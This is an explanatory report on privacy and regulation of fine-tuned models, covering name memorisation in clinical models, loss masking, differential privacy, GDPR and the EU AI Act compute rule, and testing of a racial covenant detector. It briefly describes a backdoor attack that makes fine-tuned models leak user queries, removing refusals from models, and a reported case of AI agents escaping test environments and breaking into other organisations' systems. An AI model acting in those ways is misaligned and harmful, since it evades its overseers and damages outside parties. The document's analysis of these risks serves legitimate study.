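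Later training doesn't reliably remove what a model has memorised. Me-LLaMA, an earlier medical model trained on MIMIC-III, reproduced 30-token passages from that database in 15.3% of tests, compared with 0.1% for Llama 2. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned another medical model, Meditron, on exam questions, it still reproduced most of the clinical guidelines it had memorised. A team that fine-tunes someone else's clinical model may therefore publish traces of patient records it has never seen.

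Szep and colleagues studied a case closer to the covenant detector, in which names appear in the model's input documents but not in the outputs it is trained to produce. One of their datasets contained 26,306 German discharge summaries from a Munich hospital, and the task was to write the follow-up plan. Given a 50-token prefix, the smallest model produced the correct name only once before fine-tuning and less than once on average afterwards. The team then made the names easier to recover by supplying the first character.

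| Model | Names extracted before fine-tuning (different names) | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25 (15) | 46 (14), average of five runs |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40 (22) | 57 (25) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83 (41) | 48 (29) |

Szep and colleagues conclude that models memorise names that occur only in their inputs. These counts only weakly support that, because a model that had never seen the summaries could produce about as many different names, and the largest of the three models produced fewer after fine-tuning. Better evidence is that the fine-tuned 1B model assigned noticeably higher probabilities to the names in the summaries than the original model did.

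Comparing with the base model is just as important for the study's looser measure, which counts any name that appears anywhere in the dataset. When the team told the fine-tuned 1B model that it was helping with data recovery, it produced 17,725 different names that appear in the summaries, compared with 17,282 for the untuned model.

How often a name occurred in the summaries explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the model produced it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorised them only with a roughly tenfold increase in the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. At a LoRA rank of 8, the team still extracted 40 names in total, 17 of them distinct, so a small LoRA correction does not guarantee privacy. Increasing the rank to 64 left the total at 40 but raised the number of distinct names to 23.

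Szep and colleagues did not release any weights trained on sensitive material, and Li and colleagues released only models trained on public datasets.

### Loss masking

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the loss. For a language model, it is

L = Σ mₜ × (−log P(xₜ | x₍₁…ₜ₋₁₎)),

where xₜ is token t, and mₜ is 1 if that token counts and 0 if it doesn't. Loss masking sets mₜ to 0 for chosen tokens, usually all those in the input. The model still reads them, but training doesn't reward it for predicting them.

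Take an invented deed that reads "Buyer Ada Brown. Caucasians only", with the desired answer "Yes: Caucasians only". Treating each word as one token and ignoring punctuation, the model might begin with these probabilities:

| Token | Part | Probability | −log P | mₜ | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Input | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Ada | Input | 0.001 | 6.91 | 0 | 0 |
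| Brown | Input | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0 | 0 |
| Caucasians | Input | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0 | 0 |
| only | Input | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | Answer | 0.80 | 0.22 | 1 | 0.22 |
| Caucasians | Answer | 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.11 |
| only | Answer | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |

The masked loss is 0.38. Without masking it would be 19.5, and the buyer's name would account for more than half of that because names are hard to predict. The quickest way to reduce the unmasked loss would be to memorise that "Brown" follows "Buyer Ada", which would not reduce the masked loss.

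It doesn't make the weights independent of the name, however. The model computes the probability of "Yes" after reading the whole deed. For a matrix W inside the model, the adjustment at each training step is proportional to

Σ δₜhₜᵀ,

where hₜ is the list of numbers entering the matrix at token t, and δₜ measures how a change in the matrix's output at that token would affect the loss. At "Brown", δₜ is usually not zero, because the answer tokens draw on what the model computed there. If the buyer had been Joe Stone, the final weights would have been slightly different.

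Information could leak, for example, if the model sees the same page many times and learns to associate "Ada Brown" with the answer "Yes". It would then hold a trace of the name without having been trained to write it. Masking also does not prevent membership inference based on the answer, since an attacker who has the deed can check whether the fine-tuned model gives the exact answer in the training data an unusually high probability.

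### How much leakage remains after masking

Two studies have tested whether masking, which excludes prompts from the training loss, protects against attackers who tamper with training to make a model leak. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) tested an attack that relied on a backdoor, a hidden behaviour planted before the victim fine-tunes the model. With masking, the attack could no longer extract users' queries, though the test covered only one dataset. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested four combinations of model and dataset. Masking reduced near-verbatim extraction in every case, but tampering still made the models' output more similar to the training prompts in all four combinations. Masking seems to protect exact wording better than it protects the gist, and the gist of a medical note can itself be sensitive.

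In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) examined ordinary fine-tuning at OpenAI, with no tampering. They planted canaries, which are invented training records containing a known secret, and computed the loss only on the answers. In one experiment, gpt-oss-20b learned to classify customers' questions to a bank, and each canary's answer also included a customer's name and a four-digit reference code. In some runs the code also appeared in the input, so the model could copy it, while in others the team blacked it out of the input.

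After training, they hid the code and ranked all 10,000 possible codes by how likely the model considered each one. If the right code has rank r among N candidates, its exposure is

log₂ N − log₂ r.

The maximum here is 13.29, when the right code comes first, and random guessing gives a median of about 1.

When the model could copy the code from the input, median exposure stayed below 1.2 even after each canary had appeared 64 times. When the input hid the code, median exposure reached the maximum by 16 appearances. A model can reproduce a detail in the input by copying it, but has to memorize a detail that appears only in the answer to get it right.

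Removing patients' names from only the input could cause more memorisation than leaving them in throughout. Suppose a hospital team trains a model to turn notes into discharge letters, and removes names from the notes but forgets to remove them from the letters. The model must then predict each name from the rest of the note, which is the condition that produced the most memorisation.

Schwarzschild and colleagues warn against treating low exposure as a general privacy guarantee. Encoding the code in the input instead of showing it plainly gave results between the two extremes. Exposure also depended on when a record appeared in training and on the other canaries in the training data. In one test, moving the same eight appearances from the start of training to the end raised a smaller model's median exposure from 3.26 to 6.80. But for gpt-oss-20b, later records were less exposed when the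 learning rate shrank towards the end of training.

Every secret in the study appeared in an answer, so the study doesn't directly measure leakage of a name that appears only in a masked input, such as a buyer's name in a deed. Szep and colleagues kept names out of the answers but did not compare training with and without masking. The evidence suggests that leakage of exact text from masked inputs is usually small, but nobody has shown that it is zero.

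### The covenant detector's privacy claim

*AI for Scaling Legal Reform* argues in its ethical statement that masking the loss means the model "cannot learn to generate anything in its input". Taken literally, this is wrong, because the detector's job is to copy part of its input. The covenant it quotes appears in both the deed and the answer, and the loss is masked only on the deed.

The team's check of the quoted covenants for private information was essential, because the detector could directly memorise the answers. The risk is also low because the detector can copy the covenant from the page it is given. Its second version corrects the spelling, but correcting "Causasan" doesn't require it to remember a particular deed. Any covenant it did memorise would be a standard clause that appears in many deeds.

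The remaining concern is the buyers' and sellers' names, which appear only in the masked input. They don't help the model spot a covenant, so training does little to make the model retain them. Leaving out Santa Clara records from after 1980 gives stronger protection for Social Security numbers, because the model can't reveal records that weren't in its training data.

The model card from RegLab suggests that the team removed names before training. Removal protects the names the team finds better than loss masking does, because the model never processes them. But someone has to find the names, which is hard in badly scanned deeds. Loss masking covers every input token, so nobody has to identify the sensitive ones. A hospital should use both, and remove names from the answers as well as the inputs.

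The claim of no additional privacy risk rests on how RegLab trained the model, and the ethical statement mentions no attempt to extract anything from it. The team could test the claim with little effort by giving the model the text of its training pages up to each buyer's name, counting how often it gets the name right, and doing the same with the original Mistral 7B. It could also have added a few dozen deeds with invented names to the training data to check whether the model reproduced them. The results would almost certainly be reassuring for old deeds, and even a leak would do little harm. Another team shouldn't apply the same reasoning to patient notes without running these tests.

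### Differential privacy

Differential privacy provides a mathematical limit on what a model can reveal about any one training record. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except for one record. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

A small ε means that including the record barely changes which model training is likely to produce. δ, often set to 0.00001, is a small allowance for cases where that limit fails.

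As Ertan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *PACZero*, the standard method calculates a separate adjustment for each record at every training step and shrinks any that exceed a fixed limit, so that no record can have a large effect. It then adds random noise to the combined adjustment. Software tracks the total privacy loss over all the steps.

If a record is equally likely to have been in or out of the training data, an attacker can guess correctly with probability at most

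1 − (1 − δ) / (1 + e^ε).

| ε | Highest possible success rate for membership inference |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73.1% |
| 2 | 88.1% |
| 6 | 99.8% |

Szep and colleagues mostly used differential privacy with an ε of 6, which guarantees very little privacy in the worst case. Real attacks usually reveal much less than the worst case allows, so differential privacy may still help in practice. On the discharge summaries, the model trained with it produced 79% fewer names from anywhere in the dataset, on average. When given the first character, though, the model still revealed 13 different patient names, compared with 14 without differential privacy.

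The cost in accuracy depended heavily on the task.

| Task | Documents | Score without differential privacy | Score with ε = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing follow-up plans (text similarity) | 26,306 | 0.719 | 0.701 |
| Classifying synthetic financial documents (accuracy) | about 30,000 | 0.872 | 0.748 |
| Extracting facts from pathology reports (F1) | 2,553 | 0.862 | 0.551 |

The pathology model lost the most accuracy, probably because it had the fewest documents and the noise is harder to average out over a small dataset. This is a problem for specialist clinics, which have few records and whose patients are easier to identify. Reducing ε to 2 lowered accuracy on the financial documents further, to 0.662.

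The standard guarantee also applies per record rather than per patient. If a patient has ten notes, that patient's protection is roughly what a single note would get at ten times the ε. A hospital should therefore treat all of a patient's notes as one record.

Szep and colleagues often found a better balance by training the model, after ordinary fine-tuning, to prefer text with the names masked. With the first character supplied, the number of names extracted from the 8B model fell from 48 to 3, while the task score fell from 0.739 to 0.701. But they assumed an attacker who could only send queries to the model. Someone with the weights can train the model further, as OpenAI did to remove refusals from gpt-oss, and might reverse the effect of the masking training. Differential privacy has the advantage that later training cannot weaken its guarantee.

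Ertan and colleagues propose a method that limits membership inference to 50% in theory, with model accuracy within two points of the same training method without protection. The guarantee covers only which half of a pool of records the developer used, on the assumption that an attacker may know the whole pool. It doesn't cover the contents of the pool, which a hospital needs to keep secret. The tests used film reviews and general reading questions, not patient notes.

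### When European law treats a model as anonymous

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data but not to anonymous information. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, addressed AI models in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. It said that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous, and asked authorities to decide case by case whether a model is.

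Under the Board's test, a model is anonymous only if the likelihood is "insignificant" that someone could either extract personal data about the people in the training records directly from the model, including by statistical inference, or obtain such data by querying it, intentionally or not. The assessment must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

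The developer must be able to document the answer. Relevant evidence includes how it selected and cleaned the data, whether it used methods such as differential privacy, and how the model stood up to membership inference and extraction attacks. The Board expects authorities to consider whether a model is publicly available or only for internal use. Attackers can inspect published weights directly and without a time limit, so a test that only queries the model is weak evidence.

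The Yale model would almost certainly fail, since it reproduced hundreds of names from patient notes. The Munich models are a harder case, because the base models could produce a similar number of names. A regulator would have to decide whether a correct name shows that the weights contain data about a patient or is just a good guess. A record-by-record comparison with the base model is the most useful evidence a developer could offer. The question would hardly arise for the covenant detector, even in Europe, because most of the people named in the deeds have died and the GDPR doesn't protect the dead.

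If a model isn't anonymous, publishing it means disclosing personal data. The developer needs a legal basis for that and, for health records, must also meet one of the GDPR's narrower conditions for sensitive data. A licence that forbids extracting training data wouldn't remove these requirements.

In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that data with names replaced by codes may be personal for one holder but not for another, depending on whether each can identify the people. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding a similar rule to the GDPR. This approach could help a hospital that shares a model with a single partner who cannot identify patients. It helps much less if the hospital publishes the weights, because the people who download them may include former staff, relatives and others who know enough to recognise a patient.

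## The EU AI Act: when a fine-tuner takes on a developer's duties

Under the GDPR, a fine-tuner's duties depend on whether the model can reveal information about people. Under the EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, the rules for models depend largely on how much computation went into training, and the rules for finished products depend on what people use them for. A fine-tuner can therefore fall outside the rules for models but still be subject to the rules for products.

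The Act's rules for models cover general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Whoever develops such a model and puts it on the EU market under their own name is its provider. A provider must write technical documentation for regulators, give separate documentation to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The most advanced models count as having "systemic risk", and their providers must also evaluate them for serious dangers, report incidents and protect the weights from theft.

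### The one-third rule

The Act acknowledges that people may fine-tune general-purpose models into new ones, but it does not specify when this makes the fine-tuner a provider. The answer comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published that July. A modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test for this is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original:

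C(modification) > C(original) / 3.

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, each a single step of arithmetic. Fine-tuners often don't know how many operations it took to train the original model. If they can't estimate the number, they use a fixed threshold instead. For a base model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations, because the Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵. For any other base model, it is a third of 10²³, because the Commission normally treats a model that generates language as general-purpose above 10²³.

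The threshold is relative because training on a given amount of text takes more computation in a larger model. A fixed threshold would apply to someone who trained a large model on a modest dataset but not to someone who trained a small model on far more text. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. Its *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

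A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the modification, and the copyright policy and data summary have to cover only the data used for it. A company that continued training an open model on a huge archive of court records, for example, would have to summarise the archive but not the text the original developer had used. The Commission describes no such limit for the extra duties attached to systemic risk. If the base model was a systemic-risk model and the modifier crosses the threshold, the modified model is presumed to be one too, and the modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks.

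Responsibility for a modified model is less clear below the threshold. The law firm Orrick warns in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that it is not always clear whether the original provider, the modifier or both should bear the burden. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) traces part of the problem to the Act's lack of a clear definition of a model, which leaves it uncertain whether some modified models are regulated at all.

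### An estimate for the covenant detector

For a large language model of the usual design, the Commission accepts the approximation

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens processed in training. RegLab's detector has 7.24 billion weights, and the team trained it on about 3,040 pages. If a page averages 922 tokens, one pass over the data takes

6 × 7.24 billion × (3,040 × 922) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations.

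| | Operations |
|---|---|
| One pass over the detector's training pages | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Ten passes | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| One pass over all 84 million pages of Santa Clara's records | 3.4 × 10²¹ |
| Fallback threshold for an ordinary general-purpose base model | 3.3 × 10²² |
| Fallback threshold for a base model with systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

RegLab would have needed about 270,000 passes over its pages to reach the lower threshold. Training once on every page the county holds would have used only a tenth of that compute. According to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*, the Commission's earlier draft, from April 2025, put the one-third threshold at roughly 3 × 10²¹ floating-point operations, about what one pass over the whole county archive would have used.

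The estimate leaves out the instructions and the model's answers, which add a little to each page, and the early versions that the team trained to help with labelling. But the factor of 6 is too high for LoRA. About 2 of the 6 operations calculate adjustments to the weights, and LoRA freezes nearly all the weights, so 4 would be closer. The Commission allows an error of 30% in such estimates, but here even a thousandfold error would not matter.

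The fallback also depends on nobody being able to estimate how much computation Mistral 7B took. The paper that introduced the model does not give the number of training tokens, but the detector has essentially the same number of weights as its base, so P cancels out and the test compares only tokens. One pass over RegLab's pages is 2.8 million tokens. That would exceed a third of Mistral 7B's training tokens only if Mistral had used fewer than 8.4 million, about as much text as 9,100 pages of deeds and far too little to produce a working chatbot.

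Mistral 7B may not meet the Commission's measure for a general-purpose model, which is more than 10²³ operations of training compute. It would do so only if it was trained on more than about 2.3 trillion tokens. The measure is only indicative, though, and a model below it can still qualify if it performs a wide range of tasks well.

RegLab has two other reasons not to worry. Uploading a model to a public repository can count as placing it on the EU market, even for a developer in California, but only if it happens "in the course of a commercial activity". A university lab giving software to county recorders probably doesn't meet that condition. And because RegLab published the model before August 2025, it would not have to meet any duties as a provider until August 2027.

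### What a count of operations misses

The dangerous fine-tunes described earlier also took little computation. Betley's team needed only 6,000 examples to make GPT-4o give violent advice. The Yale team used 10,000 patient records. If each record ran to 2,000 tokens and the team made ten passes with its eight-billion-weight model, training took about 10¹⁹ operations, less than one three-thousandth of the lower fallback threshold. Yet the model could reproduce hundreds of patients' names. Data protection law would apply to its release, but a fine-tuner could not tell from the computation test that there was anything to check.

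The one-third figure is not a complete safe harbour for fine-tuners. In the guidelines, it is only an indication of a significant change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the Commission reserves the right to judge each case. Someone who uses little compute to strip the refusals from a model with systemic risk has arguably changed that risk a great deal. The FAQ, however, presents the figure as the rule itself, and a fine-tuner who relied on it would have a reasonable defence. Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

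The definition of a significant change can also miss privacy harms. A fine-tuned model can leak patient records, or become slightly worse at judging privacy, without becoming more general, more capable or a systemic risk.

### Duties that follow from use

The Act's other main set of rules applies to AI systems, meaning finished tools that people can use. A model becomes part of a system when someone adds components such as a user interface. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. These include systems used in eight sensitive areas listed in Annex III of the Act, including employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. They also include systems built into products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices, an example the European Commission gives.

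The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, keep logs, govern its data, provide for human oversight and register the system in an EU database. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) adds that the provider must state the system's accuracy and the measures used in the instructions, although the Act does not prescribe how to test accuracy.

Under *Article 25* of the Act, someone who did not build a high-risk system can become its provider in any of three ways:

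- putting their own name or trademark on it
- substantially modifying it, if it remains high-risk
- changing the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

The last of these needs no training. Suppose a bank took a tool for reading property deeds and used it to assess mortgage applicants' creditworthiness from their property records. The bank might only have to write new instructions, but it would take on all the duties of a high-risk provider. If it had downloaded only the weights and built its own system around them, it would probably be the provider anyway.

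The original provider of a repurposed system is then no longer responsible for that version, but must still help the new provider. Since an amendment in July 2026, this has included disclosing known limitations and failure modes and giving technical access for testing. A finding like RegLab's, that its model sometimes mistakes fair-housing clauses for racial covenants, would have to be passed on. A provider can avoid the duty to cooperate by clearly specifying that no one should turn its system into a high-risk one, which is a good reason to say so on the model card.

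Retraining a high-risk system does not count as a substantial modification if the provider planned for it in the original conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. How this will work in practice is unsettled. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, noted in June that the Commission's AI Office was still writing guidelines on substantial modification and on how responsibility passes from one party to the next.

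Article 10 comes closest to legally requiring a tool to suit the place where people use it. Data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system must take into account the particular "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which the provider intends it to be used. If a company fine-tuned a diagnostic tool on hospital notes from Connecticut and sold it in Germany as a high-risk medical device, it would have to consider how German patients, hospitals and records differ. Testing the tool on German records would be the obvious way to show that it had considered those differences.

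This falls short of a duty to validate locally. The requirement applies only "to the extent required by the intended purpose", and the article sets no minimum number of local records or level of accuracy. It also applies only to high-risk systems. A tool that finds old clauses in deeds does not clearly belong to any high-risk category, so under the Act a European land registry could probably adopt RegLab's detector without testing it on any local deeds.

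### The open-source exemptions

Unless the model poses systemic risk, a provider that releases a general-purpose model openly does not have to prepare technical documentation, supply documentation to firms that build on the model, or appoint an EU representative. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, because publishing weights reveals little about that data.

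To qualify, the developer must publish the model's weights, its architecture and information on how to use it, charge nothing for the model, and choose a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute it. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences meet the last condition, but licences that restrict use to research or require large companies to get separate permission do not.

The status of the "responsible AI licences" is less certain. The Commission accepts safety restrictions that are proportionate and target uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. Elsewhere in the same guidelines, however, it lists attribution and sharing on similar terms as the only restrictions on use it allows. A developer may verify users' identities before a download, but if it collects their personal data for anything beyond security, the Commission treats this like charging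 a price. A registration list like the one RegLab could have kept would therefore have to collect personal data only for security.

The Act has a separate exemption for systems released under open-source licences, but it does not remove the heaviest duties. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* explains that the exemption does not cover systems that are high-risk, fall under the Act's prohibitions, or have transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine.

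Another exemption does not cover most language models. The maker of a high-risk system must normally have a written agreement with each component supplier on what information and help the supplier will provide. Suppliers who publish components under an open-source licence are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. Taken literally, this rule requires a medical device company that downloads a free general-purpose model to have a written agreement with whoever published it. A small team may not want to sign one, and the company would then have to find another model.

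### Enforcement since August 2026

The Act's first substantive amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026. Its most significant change, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), was to postpone many of the high-risk duties. These duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive areas in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to the Commission's AI Act Service Desk. The one-third rule is in the guidelines rather than the Act, and the Commission does not appear to have revised it.

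The Commission gained enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, order their recall from the market, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

In practice, the AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions with companies and use its formal powers only if those fail, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. The first known test of this approach concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on 6 December that formal proceedings could open that month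 or in January. No action against a fine-tuner is publicly known, so it is unclear how strictly the Commission will apply the one-third rule.

### Whether computation is the right test

The main argument for the rule is that it is easy to apply. A fine-tuner can work out whether it takes on a developer's duties before training starts, using two numbers it already has. A test of capabilities would require experts and benchmarks and lead to disputes about what counts as a significant change, and most of that effort would go into assessing harmless models. Asking every team with a few thousand labelled pages to prepare a regulatory file would be hard to justify.

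The Commission calls computation "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) criticises the 10²⁵ threshold for assuming that regulators can reliably measure training computation, that the threshold separates risky models from safer ones, and that it will stay useful as methods improve. No regulator has an independent way to check the figures developers report. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four ways to build a highly capable model while staying below a threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller model that someone else has already trained.

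Under the relative threshold, a company that trains a language model from scratch with 2 × 10²³ operations will normally be a provider, but a company that uses ten times as many, 2 × 10²⁴, to modify an open model that took 10²⁵ to train normally will not. It is also odd that the second company can use more computation before any duties begin, since it starts with a far more capable model and so can probably do more harm. The Commission would reply that training on the same data takes more computation in a larger model. That is a good reason to treat the two companies' datasets equally, but it doesn't justify ignoring the difference in what their models can do.

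An alternative is to classify modifications by kind. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* describes a proposal by Hacker and Holweg under which minor fine-tuning and changes to a model's standing instructions would be insubstantial, while jailbreaking, substantial fine-tuning and training on human feedback would be substantial. This would cover someone who removes refusals at little cost, but also a team that used human feedback to train a model to write shorter summaries. It also does not define the boundary between minor and substantial fine-tuning, which the one-third rule was meant to settle.

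The rule is defensible for deciding who has to write documentation, since little is lost if a small deed-reading model lacks a copyright policy. It is much weaker for models with systemic risk, where a modification that takes little compute can undo the safeguards the original provider had to put in place. For those models, the Commission could keep the threshold and add a short list of modifications that give the fine-tuner a developer's duties regardless of compute, beginning with deliberately removing refusals and training on data that the original developer left out as hazardous.

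## The racial covenant detector in other counties

A California county has little legal reason to test RegLab's detector on its own deeds, because AB 1466 does not hold recorders liable for covenants they miss. But RegLab warns in its model card that accuracy may fall where deeds have a different layout, legal language or history, and it recommends "jurisdiction-specific validation". Several other places have worked with the detector since Santa Clara, but nobody appears to have published the results of a local test.

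### San Francisco, Yolo County and Nevada

After finishing in Santa Clara, the RegLab team worked with the City and County of San Francisco, Yolo County, and researchers at the University of Nevada, Reno. The 2026 journal version of *AI for Scaling Legal Reform* reports that the system performs "robustly" across these places without further fine-tuning. It gives no precision, recall or page count for any of them, and the three partners do not appear to have published error rates either.

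The article adds that this experience is consistent with the team's results on deeds from Texas, Ohio and Pennsylvania, but it gives no separate scores for those states. It is also unclear how many of their deeds were in the test, because one passage describes all 739 test pages as coming from Santa Clara County, while another mentions test documents from elsewhere. Counties in those states also supplied training pages, and it is easier for a model to do well on new pages from a county in its training data than on pages from a county that wasn't included. The team could have tested the harder case by, for example, leaving every Ohio deed out of training and then scoring the model on Ohio.

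Yolo has published the most about its results. In March, Yolo County (2026) reported that it had modified 1,172 documents containing discriminatory language, affecting 58 subdivisions and about 8,187 parcels. In Davis Vanguard's *Inside the Effort to Remove Racial Covenants from Yolo County's Property Records*, Jesse Salinas, the county's clerk-recorder, put the cost of the whole project at nearly $1 million. Stanford's help was free, and Salinas said a vendor would have been very expensive.

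Yolo County spent most of the money on making the archive searchable and preserving it. Its *Implementation Plan* covers 2.3 million documents, of which 810,606 had to be digitised first. The project cost a little over 40 cents per document in the archive, or about $850 per document modified. If Yolo's documents average 2.5 pages, as Santa Clara's deeds do, running the language model over all of them at Santa Clara's rate would cost less than $300. A free model saves a county the price of a commercial search, but most of Yolo's costs would have remained.

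We can't infer the detector's accuracy from the 1,172 modified documents, because RegLab's model may have found nearly all of them or only some. Salinas (2026), in *Restrictive Covenant Modification Program Update*, credits text-recognition technology with identifying the language and lists Stanford as one of several partners. The county's plan also allowed staff to find covenants by reading documents.

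Comparing the two counties' totals is a weak test of whether Yolo missed covenants. If all the modified documents date from before September 1970, they make up about one in 430 of Yolo's records from that period, compared with about one in 335 deeds in Santa Clara, at 2.5 pages a deed. If Yolo had missed a quarter of its covenants, its true figure would be about one in 320, which would look just as plausible.

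The San Francisco Assessor-Recorder's Office, in *Remove discriminatory racial covenants*, explains how the city redacts deeds but doesn't say how many covenants it has found. In Nevada, the University of Nevada, Reno's *The Racist Covenants Research Project* reports that students and faculty documented more than 6,843 covenants in Washoe County, which includes Reno, during the 2023–24 academic year. RegLab had not yet released its model, so the researchers probably found them without it. Their collection could be a good test of the detector.

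Other counties may be using the model without RegLab's help. RegLab invites interested jurisdictions to contact it but warns that it cannot answer all of them. Anyone can download the weights, but those without its help will have to judge the results themselves.

### What 739 test pages could show

In the original test, the detector raised no false alarms. But only about 180 of the test pages had no covenant, which is a small sample for judging a tool that will read millions of pages. If the true false-alarm rate is f, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n pages without a covenant is

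(1 − f)ⁿ.

A detector with a false-alarm rate of about 1.65% would still have a one in 20 chance of raising no false alarms on 180 pages without a covenant. Over 7.2 million pages, it would raise about 119,000. According to the article, "roughly 7 in 10" test pages had a covenant, which would imply about 220 pages without one. The same calculation with 220 pages gives about 97,000 false alarms.

False alarms would far outnumber the real covenants because fewer than 2 in 1,000 of the archive's records contain one, compared with 7 in 10 in the test. With 119,000 false flags and about 8,600 correct ones, precision would be 7%. A tool could therefore have achieved 100% precision on the test and still been almost useless to the county's lawyers.

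In the full Santa Clara run, the detector flagged only about 8,600 deeds, so it cannot have raised 119,000 false alarms. The team found two errors in its sample of 200 flagged results, which suggests about 86 false alarms in the whole archive, or 12 per million pages. At the pessimistic end of the team's confidence interval, there would be about 310, or 43 per million.

Another county can't assume the same precision. If π is the prevalence of covenants and r is the detector's recall,

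precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

The table applies this formula to four invented counties, with recall fixed at 99.4%. The first resembles Santa Clara.

| Pages with a covenant, per million | False alarms, per million pages without one | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 12 | 99% |
| 120 | 12 | 91% |
| 1,200 | 120 | 91% |
| 120 | 120 | 50% |

In the last county, half of the pages the lawyers receive contain no covenant, even though the detector wrongly flags only about one in 8,000 of the pages without one.

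Recall depends on which covenants are in the test, though not on how common covenants are. The first 3,000 pages that the team labelled all contained words such as "Mongolian" or "Asiatic", and the team found deeds from other states by searching for phrases such as "No person of". A covenant without the usual words could enter the collection only if an early version of the model flagged it or the team happened to sample it from the unflagged pages. The measured recall of keyword search is therefore probably too high, because the team chose pages partly by keyword, and the detector's measured recall may be too high for the same reason.

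The detector does more than match keywords, and according to the team, it found some oddly phrased covenants that human reviewers had missed. But nobody has measured what share of oddly phrased covenants it finds, and some covenants are hard for anyone to recognise. The preprint of *AI for Scaling Legal Reform* gives the example of a Detroit covenant against buyers who "would be injurious to the locality". The covenant did not mention race, but in 1927 the Michigan Supreme Court upheld a reading that excluded African Americans.

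### The fair-housing errors

The detector mistook some fair-housing clauses for racial covenants. Under one such clause, from the 1970s, owners could not "forbid or restrict" the sale or lease of a unit to people of a particular race, colour, religion, ancestry or national origin. The original test did not reveal this error, probably because its Santa Clara pages all dated from before the 1940s.

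A clause like this has most of the features of a racial covenant, including a prohibition, a property transfer and a reference to race. The team's training pages contained nothing similar, so the model could get its training examples right without learning to distinguish a clause that imposes discrimination from one that bans it. The errors were particularly common in badly scanned documents.

The model usually gave these clauses low confidence scores, so the team's 75% confidence cut-off removed more than 90% of the false alarms from the 1960s and 1970s. It removed none of the covenants the team knew to be real. The team also discarded any passage containing the phrase "fair housing".

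This worked well in Santa Clara, but another county should check it before copying it. The comparison covers only covenants the team already knew about, and the team acknowledges in the preprint that a few unusual ones may score below the cut-off. In a county with worse scans, ordinary covenants might also get low scores.

The phrase filter also has weaknesses, since it misses anti-discrimination clauses that use other words and could remove a passage that combines an old covenant with a later fair-housing notice. Such passages are possible because most of the post-1970 covenants that the detector found were in older deeds refiled for reference.

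Sending low-scoring pages to a clerk is safer than discarding them. If there are too many to review, the county could label a few hundred fair-housing clauses and fine-tune the model again.

Fair-housing clauses could cause the detector more problems in other archives. About 1.5 million of Yolo's documents date from 1985 or later, after the period RegLab searched in Santa Clara. Few are likely to contain a new racial covenant, but many could contain a promise not to discriminate. It is unclear whether Yolo ran the detector on these records or searched them another way.

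### Why missed covenants are hard to count

To measure recall, a county has to find out what the detector missed, and the obvious method is to read a random sample of unflagged pages. Suppose Santa Clara's staff read 3,000 and found no covenants. By the same calculation as before, up to 0.1% of unflagged pages, or about 7,200, could still contain one. The detector found roughly 8,500 real covenants, so its recall could be as low as 54%.

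Showing that recall was at least 95% would require reading about 48,000 unflagged pages without finding a covenant. At a page a minute, this would take 800 hours.

Covenants that people have already found by hand are far more informative. If the detector finds all of k known covenants, the 95% lower limit on its recall is

0.05^(1/k).

The limit is 95% for 60 known covenants and 99% for 300. Checking 60 known covenants can therefore give as much assurance as reading 48,000 random pages.

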